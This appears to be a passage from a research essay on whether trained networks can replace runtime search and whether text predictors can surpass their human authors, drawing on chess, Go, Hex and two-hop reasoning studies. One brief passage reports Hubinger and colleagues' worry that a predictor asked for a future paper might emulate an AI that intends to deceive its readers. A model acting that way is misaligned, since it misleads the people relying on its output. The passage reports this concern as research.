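| 270-million transformer | – | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish, its teacher) |

With one pass per move, Leela played about as well as the transformer did with thirty. Evaluating the position after each legal move added 126 rating points for Leela and 215 for AlphaZero, but these tests used a different output of the network, so the extra passes may not explain the whole gain. A full tree search added another 440 to 480 points. The transformer was rated 412 points below its teacher, so it should score about one point in twelve games against that teacher.

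Larger networks did better, but the gains got smaller. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and going from 136 to 270 million added 40. Ruoss and colleagues can't say whether further growth would close the gap. In smaller networks of a fixed size, adding layers helped only up to about 16. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also trains a transformer on positions labelled by a chess engine, Stockfish 17.

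In some chess positions, a good concept may help more than a long search. A fortress is a defensive set-up that the stronger side can never break through. Engines often misjudge fortresses because they see an advantage and no forced draw, however far they look ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that a Leela network with 240 million adjustable numbers recognised one as a draw and found the only move that saved the game. This supports the reply about better concepts, at least for chess. But Leela's networks learn from huge numbers of games, and a fortress is a pattern that recurs often.

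### Searching inside the network

A chess network that finds a strong move in a single pass could be recognising a familiar pattern or looking ahead within its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs of looking ahead in Leela. Its network has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can see which squares hold the information that matters. From 900,000 puzzles, the team kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

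The researchers replaced the information stored at one square with information from a slightly altered position. When they did this in a middle layer at the target square of White's second move, h4 in the example, the probability of the correct first move fell sharply, on average by enough to turn 50% into 13%. Leaving out the square where the two positions differed and the target of the first move, the most important other square would have lowered it only to about 37%. So the network was using information about a move that White could not yet make.

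They also found that an attention operation carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first one. Setting just one of the operation's about 1.5 million numbers to zero could reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple program to read White's second move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time.

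These results come from puzzles that the researchers picked because looking ahead was likely to matter. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible lines, though this behavior varies greatly with the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer Leela network works on different candidate moves largely in parallel. The theory of shallow circuits allows this kind of comparison.

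The network can get the comparison wrong even when it is easy. In one position that Lin and colleagues examined, White could checkmate at once with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%, apparently because it overestimated the defensive importance of one of White's pawns. A program that tried each legal move and checked for mate would have found the checkmate immediately.

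*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) shows that this kind of mistake is common. The researchers passed each layer's results straight to Leela's output stage to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, some earlier layer had the right move but the final output was different. The later layers had shifted towards safer play, usually away from a sacrifice. When the researchers altered the internal numbers to counteract this shift, they recovered the right move in 71.7% of cases.

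The network could also have caught most of these errors with more passes. In 97% of the puzzles, running it once on the position after the correct move and once on the position after the move it chose gave the correct move a better chance of winning. Its original pass had not evaluated either position. Runtime search would have helped here because the weights held the knowledge needed to judge the answer, but one pass did not apply it.

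Networks can also learn to plan without imitating a search program. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't take back a bad push. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a network that had learned from the scores of its own attempts. Its internal plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level it sometimes walked in circles, which gave it more time to compute, and the plan improved over the first few steps. The network was recurrent, meaning it fed its internal results back into itself at every step. A transformer would have to write tokens to get the same extra computing time.

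As Shah would expect, one pass through a network can produce moves that once took a large search. But the network seems to do this partly through a small search inside its layers, which fits his critics' view, and more searching at runtime still makes the program much stronger.

### How much training replaces how much search?

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training compute and runtime compute in Hex, a game where two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On the largest board, he varied the runtime search from 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in runtime compute without changing playing strength.

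At that rate, removing a search of 512 positions takes about 200 times as much training, because 15^2.3 is about 512 and 10^2.3 is about 200. More training can't reduce the search below a single position.

The rate makes training look better than it is, because it compares multiples of two very different amounts. Training takes vastly more compute than choosing one move, so multiplying it by 200 adds an enormous amount. Jones had expected runtime search to need much less compute than extra training. He suggests this is because a search only has to improve the answer to one question, whereas training has to improve the answers to all the questions that might come up. A chess network may answer billions of questions, so the compute used to train it is spread over all of them. Humanity needs to solve quantum gravity only once. If the solution requires a search, searching for that one answer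 should take far less compute than training a network to answer every question of that difficulty without searching.

The compute needed also depends on the problem's difficulty. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute for perfect play by seven, so going from 9 × 9 to 13 × 13 would multiply it by about 2,400 if the trend continued.

Jones's training compute was mostly spent on a kind of search, because his networks learned from games in which the program searched 64 positions before each move. His results also look like those of a blind search. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games, as it would if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. Jones says this match may be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar growth in strength with training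 compute in Connect Four and Pentago, so at least that part of the result is not peculiar to Hex. There is no reliable exchange rate between training and runtime search for open scientific problems, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure one without a way to score the answers.

Training can store the results of searches in a model's weights, but it can also teach the model how to search. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters trained on text about four board games. The model could evaluate moves immediately, or a separate program could use it to guide a tree search. The tree search reached grandmaster level in chess while considering between about 100 and 1,000 moves per decision.

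The researchers also trained the model on search trees written out as text, up to three moves deep. The model learned to write its own tree before choosing a move, without an outside program. In one chess position, its immediate evaluation favoured a queen move that did not win and may have lost, while the written search found the only winning move. The model played better when it was told to write a larger tree. Training had put the whole search procedure into the weights, but the model still played better when it carried out that procedure at runtime.

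### What would training imitate?

All of these networks learned from answers, or at least from scores. Stockfish labelled the moves for the chess transformer. AlphaGo Zero and Leela learned from their own searches and from the results of their games, which the rules determine. The Sokoban network had no search to copy, but it still got feedback from the game on which attempts had succeeded. Ruoss and colleagues say that their method needs a strong source of answers from the start and is unlikely to do much better than that source.

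A model that learns from human text has no equivalent of Stockfish to learn from when nobody has solved the problem. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 OpenAI language model, gives an idea of what text alone can do in chess. It learned by predicting text, followed by some training to follow instructions. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, it reached a rating of 1,755 against other programs and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. This is respectable for a model that was not built to play chess and faced mostly new positions, but its rating was 544 points below that of the transformer that learned from Stockfish.

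Go offers a closer comparison, because it involves two networks with the same design. Silver and colleagues trained one to predict expert players' moves and compared it with AlphaGo Zero, using both networks with search. The first network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of starting to train from random play. Training improves a network at the goal it is scored on, and predicting human moves is a different goal from winning.

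Science itself may be the best substitute for a search engine, because published physics is largely what survived centuries of guessing, calculating and experimenting. A model trained on it already learns from the results of a search, and can learn both the ideas that worked and what kinds of idea they were. Chess networks do something similar when they judge positions they have never seen, but those positions follow the same rules as the training examples. The solution to quantum gravity may resemble past solutions closely enough for this to work, or it may need a concept with no precedent. The literature also omits most failed ideas, which a network would need in order to learn how physicists tell a bad idea from a good one.

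Developers could instead have a model reason at length about a problem, then train it to give the same conclusion immediately. This is AlphaGo Zero's method with written reasoning in place of tree search, and repeating it could move more and more of the reasoning into the weights. It works only if the longer reasoning is better than the quick answer. Game results eventually expose bad reasoning in Go, but in quantum gravity the model could be trained on a persuasive error and become more confident in it with each round. Where answers can be checked, as for many mathematical problems, reinforcement learning can filter out such errors. But both methods go beyond learning to predict human text, which is what the original question asks about.

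That leaves the possibility that training a network to predict text rewards it for containing the right theory. A network that contained the true laws of physics would better predict some texts, such as tables of measurements that ordinary knowledge doesn't fully explain. For quantum gravity this effect must be extremely weak, because the two older theories already account for nearly everything physicists have measured. The correct theory would therefore hardly change the probability of any existing sentence. The network would be more likely to find it as a by-product of learning other things, such as mathematical structures that are useful across many fields and happen to fit together in a way no physicist has noticed.

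## Can a text predictor know more than the people who wrote its text?

An ideal predictor of human text might have to know more than any of the people who wrote it, though it would still write much as they do. Many people assume that a model trained to predict human text can at best become as capable as its writers. We can check this assumption against the training penalty, which is simply −ln p for each token, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

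### What the penalty rewards

Take one prompt, and let p(x) be the probability that the text x really follows it in the world that produced the training data. Let q(x) be the probability that the model gives to x. The model's average penalty on this prompt is

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)],

where the sums run over all possible continuations. The equation holds for a single token and for a whole document, because a document's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

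The term −Σ p ln p is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the writing is. No model can reduce it. The term Σ p ln (p/q) is the divergence between the text and the model, which is the extra loss from having the wrong probabilities. The divergence can't be negative. Since ln t is never more than t − 1, its negative, Σ p ln (q/p), is at most Σ p (q/p − 1), which is at most zero because the probabilities in p and in q each add up to 1. The divergence is zero only when q equals p everywhere, so the best possible model gives every text exactly the probability that people write it.

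Suppose 80% of writers continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 20% with "Sydney". The ideal predictor matches these proportions, so it names the wrong city one time in five. Its average penalty is 0.50, all of it entropy. A model that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% is closer to the truth, but its average penalty is higher, at 0.93.

Real models never quite reach this ideal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that a model trained on this penalty makes errors even if every training text is correct. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

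Training averages the penalty over the prompts that occur, so a prompt that never occurs has no effect on the total. The genuine opening of a correct paper on quantum gravity is presumably such a prompt. The model's continuation of it would depend on how the network generalises from other text, which the mathematics above doesn't determine.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky argues that predicting human text can require more than human ability. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. To write the line "8633, 89, 97", a person picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them. A predictor reads from left to right, so it sees 8633 first and has to find the factors. After reading 89 it can get 97 by division, so nearly all the difficulty is in predicting 89. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still write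 the line almost instantly, but nobody knows how an ordinary computer could find the factors in a reasonable time.

He finds the same asymmetry in more ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental outcomes that perhaps no human could have predicted. People spend hours writing passages that the network has to predict one pass at a time. People also make mistakes, and predicting which mistake a person will make takes more understanding than making it.

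His critics accept that the penalty keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but they doubt we can infer much from this about what a real network will learn. One of them imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, yet a program that has learned nothing still wins a third of the time. Another points out that a network has limited capacity and will use it where it lowers the penalty most. Very few sentences depend on factorising huge numbers, so learning to do it would lower the penalty very little.

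A further reply to Yudkowsky describes two ways a model might do its most useful thinking. The model might understand the world in order to predict what a person would say, or it might reach good answers by predicting the steps a person would use to reason. To tell these apart, one could have a model forecast the end of a news story directly, then have it predict the words of a person reasoning about the story step by step. If the step-by-step forecast is better, a good part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. According to the reply, each method would probably win in some ways, because models have a feel for news stories that people lack.

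In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush measured large gains from written reasoning. These gains suggest that steps copied from human text matter a great deal in mathematics, though writing also gave the models many more forward passes. A model that depends on human steps could still go beyond its writers by taking familiar steps in a new order, or by taking more of them. But it would have no separate way to reach the answer in a single pass.

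### Why the ability may not appear in the output

Even if a model learned more than the people who wrote its training text knew, its output would still be a prediction of what they would write. For example, a model trained to predict human chess moves might be able to identify a brilliant move that no human would find, and still give it almost no probability because no human would play it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about capabilities in general. If a model predicts present-day texts, and nobody alive could plausibly do a task at a superhuman level, then asking it for predictions won't bring out superhuman ability at that task, even if the model has it.

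A model does show this ability when the source of a text is reliable. Published lists of prime factors are nearly always right, so a model that could factorise would print the correct factors for anyone who typed a number in that format. To get a theory of quantum gravity this way, we would need a kind of text that a person can begin without knowing the theory and that reliably continues with the theory. The title page of a paper looks like a natural candidate.

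### A paper that claims to solve quantum gravity

Suppose the prompt is a title page announcing a complete quantum theory of gravity. A predictor has to infer what kind of document this is before it can continue it well. The invented numbers below describe a collection of one million documents about quantum gravity. One of them is assumed to contain a true solution, which is a generous assumption because nobody knows of any.

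| Source | Documents | Share that open this way | Expected number | Probability given the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True solution | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.04% |
| Honest mistake | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 8.3% |
| Crank | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 83.3% |
| Fiction | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 8.3% |

The last column is each expected number divided by their total, 1,200.5, as Bayes' rule requires. A perfect predictor would continue with a crank's theory five times out of six and with the true one about once in 2,400 attempts. Nothing would distinguish the correct text from the others, so someone would have to generate thousands of texts and judge them, which is runtime search.

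Suppose a more detailed prompt adds that a leading journal published the paper after independent groups had repeated the calculations. If that description fits 50% of true solutions, 5% of honest mistakes, 2% of stories and 0.01% of crank papers, the probability of a true solution rises to 3.4%, but an honest mistake is now the most likely source, at 68%.

Now suppose the prompt also mentions a decisive experiment and a Nobel Prize. Say this fits 20% of the remaining true solutions, 25% of the stories, 1% of the crank papers and 0.01% of the mistakes. The true solution then reaches 9%, and fiction jumps to 91%. A novelist can invent any evidence a prompt might mention, so adding evidence of success can favour fiction.

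Hubinger and colleagues also worry about fiction, and suggest labeling every training text with its real date and web address. A user could then ask for a text from a particular site. In the example, if specifying a physics journal's address ruled out 999 of every 1,000 stories and nothing else, the probability of getting the true solution would rise to 96%. This depends on the labels in the training data being genuine.

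Even then, the predictor has learned only that the solution comes next. Someone who is certain that the next line gives a stranger's real birthday still can't write that line without knowing the date. A predictor whose probabilities matched the real ones even after this prompt would know the theory by definition. A network trained on a finite amount of text would have to infer the theory, and if it couldn't, it would spread its probability over the theories that seemed possible.

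Hubinger and colleagues tried something similar with AI alignment, which is roughly the unsolved problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it replied that there was no single solution. When they presented the title as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model announced a full solution but offered only generalities. They note that nobody can tell whether this was the best it could do. OpenAI had trained this model further with human feedback, so it was not a pure text predictor.

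Dating the paper to 2050, by which time physicists may have found the answer, makes fiction more likely, by the same arithmetic as above. The training data stops long before 2050, so the texts in it that carry that date are mostly fiction and forecasts. A model that treated the date as real would have to predict how physics develops until then.

Hubinger and colleagues guess that the models of 2023 mostly wrote what a present-day author would write when pretending to be in the future. One GPT-3.5 model often judged newspaper articles authentic when they were dated before 2022 and inauthentic when the same articles were given a later date. The results were erratic, though, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100.

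Training on texts in date order might help, because the model would always be predicting text later than anything it had seen. But it would mostly practise predicting a short time ahead, and a jump to 2050 spans decades of calculations and experiments whose results aren't in any existing text. The author of a brilliant paper from 2050 might also be an AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to chess, where an exceptionally strong game would have come from a great human player in 1990 but almost certainly from a computer in 2022. They warn that the model might then predict the output of an AI that intends to deceive its readers.

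### Models that play better than their teachers

Some models trained only to predict outperform everyone they learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on the written moves of chess games from Lichess, without showing them the board or telling them the rules. Each model learned only from players rated below a cutoff of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500.

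If a model reproduces its teachers' moves in their actual proportions, its average result is the average of theirs. Zhang and colleagues prove from this that it can't beat the best teacher if every teacher contributes equally in every position. A program can avoid this limit by sampling differently. It raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches zero the program almost always picks the most likely move.

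At a temperature (τ) of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated below 1,000 and below 1,300 played at a rating of around 1,500. Lowering the temperature from 1 raised the first model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, by Stockfish's evaluation. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions, probably ones where weak players tend to blunder.

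Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote. Suppose 100 players face a position with one good move. Twenty play it, and the other eighty split evenly among forty bad moves, two on each. A model that matches them plays the good move 20% of the time. At a temperature of τ = 0.5, the model squares each probability, which gives 0.2² = 0.04 for the good move and 40 × 0.02² = 0.016 for all the bad moves together. The good move's share is then 0.04/0.056, or 71%. The table gives the model's chance of playing the good move in this case and two others.

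| What the 100 players do | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 are right, 80 spread over 40 wrong moves | 20% | 71% | 99.6% |
| 20 are right, 50 agree on one wrong move, 30 spread over 30 others | 20% | 14% | 2.5% |
| Nobody is right | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When half the players share one mistake, the vote makes the result worse. When nobody knows the answer, no temperature can help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Quantum gravity is close to this second case. In the title page example, setting τ to 0.5 for the choice between the four sources would cut the chance of the true solution from one in 2,400 to about one in 4 million. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond human experts.

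In longer texts, temperature acts on one token at a time, so the vote decides the next word, not which theory is right.

The model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the players were too similar. In common positions, moves varied most among players rated below 1,000 and least in the group rated up to 1,500. The researchers suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player in the same way. The stronger players seem to share gaps in their understanding.

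Results from a newer model don't settle whether a transformer can also outplay the strong players it learned from. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a transformer with 210 million parameters on about 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1,800. The model played its highest-scoring legal move without any search and reached a rating of 1,837 against a weakened Stockfish. After further training on games by players rated at least 2,200, it reached 1,890. The model's ratings use Stockfish's own scale, so we can't compare them with the players' Lichess ratings.

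A prompt can also make better moves more likely. Suppose a game's text begins by stating that White won, and the model must predict White's moves. By Bayes' rule, it should multiply each move's usual probability by White's chance of winning after that move, then divide by White's overall chance of winning. If 2% of players find the best move, and White wins 90% of games after it but 50% overall, the move's probability rises from 2% to 3.6%. A move that nobody would play stays at zero. Real networks don't follow this rule exactly and may generalise further. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, an earlier system that could outperform the best example in its training data when prompted for a higher score.

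### Errors that everyone shares

Language models often share mistakes, perhaps because they learn from much the same text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that when the majority of 16 responses from one model was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16.

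Combining models helps when their errors differ. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that a suitable combination of models' forecasts beat every individual model on 94 questions about events after their training. A prediction market still beat every model by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 when both were judged at the model's training cutoff. The models' fixed training data limits how accurate any combination of them can be.

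Training itself may remove some scattered errors, even without lowering the sampling temperature. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched these frequencies would give the correct version 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct version.

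When the errors instead followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the correct version scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. It fell below 50% only because the false solutions were slightly shorter, so the models had no preference for the truth. In one other test, where the false rule spoiled only the first multiplication, they slightly preferred the correct version, and Krestnikov can't explain why. He also ran two experiments to show that the preference for truth arises because random errors are harder to compress, but neither confirmed this.

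These results come from one author's work on small models, but they fit the theory of the training penalty. They also suggest a difficulty for physics, because string theory and loop quantum gravity are each large, fairly consistent bodies of work rather than random errors. If one of them is wrong, learning to predict its literature would do little to make a network treat it as false.

### Combining what different people know

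A model can outperform the people who wrote its training text by means other than averaging. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguished three ways to outperform them and tested each with a network of invented facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts, each with limited knowledge, wrote the training texts.

Skill denoising is their term for the voting described above. When each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a GPT-2 model trained on the experts' texts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

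In skill selection, different experts know different subjects, and the model learns which experts to follow on each subject. With enough experts, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts. This works even if non-experts share a misconception, as long as the people who know a subject write about it more than those who don't. Quantum gravity may not meet this condition, since cranks write about it too. The model also can't select the right answer from what experts wrote, because nobody has the answer yet.

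Of the three, only skill generalization lets a model answer a question that none of the experts can. One expert might know who wrote a book and another where that author was born, while neither could say where the book's author was born. Abreu and colleagues gave a Llama model with a billion parameters all the single facts, along with 80,000 examples of combined facts that a single expert could have known. It then answered 34% of the questions that needed facts from two different experts, compared with 20% for guesses based on which names and relations appear together. Rephrasing the single facts in more varied ways raised this to 37%, and having the model write down the intermediate fact first raised it to over 60%.

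These questions were easy in that the model could recall each fact almost perfectly, needed to join only two, and had seen many examples of how to join them. If the pieces of a theory of quantum gravity already exist in separate parts of physics and mathematics, a model would have to find out which ones belong together, probably many more than two, without solved examples of the same kind. If the theory needs a concept that nobody has written down, the model would need what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, which they leave outside their framework.

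## Do models infer laws and facts that their training text never states?

A theory can be missing from the literature for several reasons. Two published facts might imply it, but nobody has combined them. Many published results might depend on it, though none states it. Or it might need a concept that no physicist has formed. Researchers have tested language models on small versions of each case.

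### Joining two published facts

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, showed that published papers can contain an answer that nobody has noticed. In Raynaud's disease, the blood supply to the fingers and toes shuts down in the cold. Some papers reported that these patients' blood was unusually thick and clotted too readily. Other papers, on diet, reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and slower to clot. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other. Swanson read both and proposed that fish oil might help, and a small clinical trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients.

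Language models have read far more papers than Swanson could. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asking a scientist in an interview why the models had not "been able to make a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that this points to a cure. The blogger had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and that "we just haven't asked them", but by February 2025 thought this less clear.

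AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems, so Patel's complaint no longer holds for AI in general. But those systems searched heavily at runtime, and Patel was asking what a model does with the knowledge it has memorised. Training on text doesn't reward a model for finding links like Swanson's. Papers on Raynaud's disease didn't mention fish oil before 1986, so a network that had linked the two would have predicted those papers no better. In practice, the model has to make the connection when someone asks.

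Researchers study this ability with two-hop questions, in which the answer to one question is needed to look up the next. To name the spouse of the singer of "Imagine", a model must recall that John Lennon sang it and that he married Yoko Ono. But a model that answers correctly may not have combined the two facts, because many web pages mention Ono and the song together. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing people. They taught four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate text, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Then they asked where Russ's spouse was born.

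The data contained 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the combined question with its answer, so the models could learn to join facts. The test used the other 243. The models recalled the single facts perfectly, and they did well on the combined questions if they could first write down whom Russ had married. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

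Two lookups in a row take more serial depth than one, but lack of depth doesn't seem to be the whole problem. A forward pass has to find the marriage before the birthplace, so it fails if the birthplace is stored in an earlier layer. If that were the only difficulty, about half the pairs should be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also enforced the right order in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by letting training on the marriages change only its lower layers and training on the birthplaces change only its higher ones. The model still couldn't combine the facts.

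The model did better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also sometimes succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was real. For instance, the researchers taught it that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. It recalled the invented facts almost perfectly and the real ones about 65% of the time. Without written reasoning, it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both, or very roughly a third of those for which it could recall both facts.

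Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a likely reason for the failures by looking inside a small eight-layer transformer. They trained it on invented facts and some of their combinations. It learned to combine new pairs of facts only if the second fact had already been the second step of another combination in training. For all other pairs it stayed near chance, however long it trained.

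By the fifth layer, the network had usually worked out the linking name. The upper layers then had to look up a fact about that name, but they had not learned to do this. When the network answered a single-fact question, its lower layers did the lookup and the upper layers only turned the result into an output. Other experiments suggest that learning to join invented facts takes about twice as much storage as learning them separately, as if the network had to learn each fact again for each step. This might also explain the success with Scala, since the web probably contains many texts in which people use the fact of who created it as a second step.

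Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four, so that the network ran through the same layers twice. The network could then look up anything the second time through that it could look up the first time, and it learned to join the pairs that the ordinary network had failed to join. An ordinary transformer can get a similar effect by writing down the linking name, because the next forward pass reads it in the lowest layer.

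If large models work like this, they are less likely to make discoveries without written reasoning, because an undiscovered link may well depend on a fact that nobody has used as a step towards anything else. However, the evidence comes from a tiny network and invented facts, and models might store real facts more flexibly.

Tests with natural facts give mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models still combined facts correctly on many questions when the link between the facts was a country, but on very few when it was a year. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines questions that need two, three or four facts, and finds cases where a model has learned every fact but still combines them incorrectly.

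A medium-sized model may fail to infer a fact even when its input contains the information it needs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on inputs that stated people's birth years, where finding the right year required following a link from one person to another. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of general text, were right about 50% of the time, and every other model stayed within five points of guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the input removed most of the larger transformers' advantage.

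Frontier models do better than this. Balesni and colleagues compared models' immediate answers about real facts with their answers after reasoning. The gap seemed to shrink as models grew, although the answers may have appeared in some models' training text.

Swanson's link is harder than any of these questions. A two-hop question gives a starting point and the relations to follow, but someone who asks what might help with Raynaud's disease doesn't mention thick blood. The model would have to pick that out of everything known about the disease, then get from thinning the blood to fish oil, although the papers mostly go from fish oil to its effect on blood. Models that have learned "A is B" often can't recall A when given B, a weakness called the reversal curse. Written reasoning makes it easy to join two facts, but the model still has to choose which ones, and a million facts form about 500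 billion pairs.

### Inferring a rule from scattered evidence

Training rewards a model for inferring an unstated fact if many of the training texts depend on that fact. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, tests this with a city that the training text identifies only by a number. The researchers trained a language model on statements of the distance between this city and known cities. No single statement gave enough information to identify the city, but together they did. After training, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it without writing out any reasoning.

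A distance of 340 km from London puts the city somewhere on a circle. Adding a distance of 1,050 km from Madrid leaves at most two points, and a distance of 880 km from Berlin rules out one of them. These distances never appeared together in a prompt, so the model could not do this calculation in text. Gradient descent must have done something equivalent in the weights. A network that treats the city as Paris can predict every distance from geography it has already learned, so this one change lowers the penalty on all the statements, whereas memorising a distance lowers it on only one.

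The method also worked for some abstract rules. Models trained only on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on inputs and outputs of an unknown function could write down its definition. But the ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complicated rules.

This is the best evidence that a text predictor can learn something no text states and then put it into words, but the conditions were much more favourable than they would be for quantum gravity. Every training statement about the city depended on the hidden fact, whereas hardly any sentence in the physics literature depends on the right theory of quantum gravity. The model had also already learned about Paris and only had to attach a new label to it. The equivalent in physics would be recognising that the evidence favours a theory somebody had already written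 down.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Finding a law from data without already having the right concepts is closer to what physicists do. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that the planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The same law also explains falling apples and tides, about which the ellipses tell us nothing.

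In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained on planetary orbits would infer the gravitational force behind them. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, which produced 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999).

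The researchers next trained the same network to predict forces, giving it 1% of the true values for our own solar system. Its predictions were badly wrong, although a network that already represented the orbits in Newton's terms should have needed little more data. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to find the formula that best matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), which makes no physical sense. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities as input, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

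Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb. They found something similar in a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. It had evidently kept only the information it needed to predict the next move.

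The positions in the orbit test contain little information about a planet's mass, because light and heavy planets follow almost the same path around a sun. The network could hardly have learned from them how the force depends on mass, but this doesn't explain why it also got the dependence on distance wrong.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. At the start of training, the network had no information that interval 3,500 was next to interval 3,501. Even after training, its internal map of the positions was blurred, so it couldn't measure the distance r that it needed to compute gravity's 1/r² force.

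The new study gave the network the positions as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, so the researchers added random noise to the training positions to teach the network to recover from errors. The predictions became more accurate than with tokens, but the network still didn't clearly represent the force. The force could be estimated from the network's internal numbers using a linear formula with an R² of only about 0.9, compared with 0.998 for the size and direction of the ellipse. The network was fitting a curve to all the earlier positions and extending it, as Kepler did.

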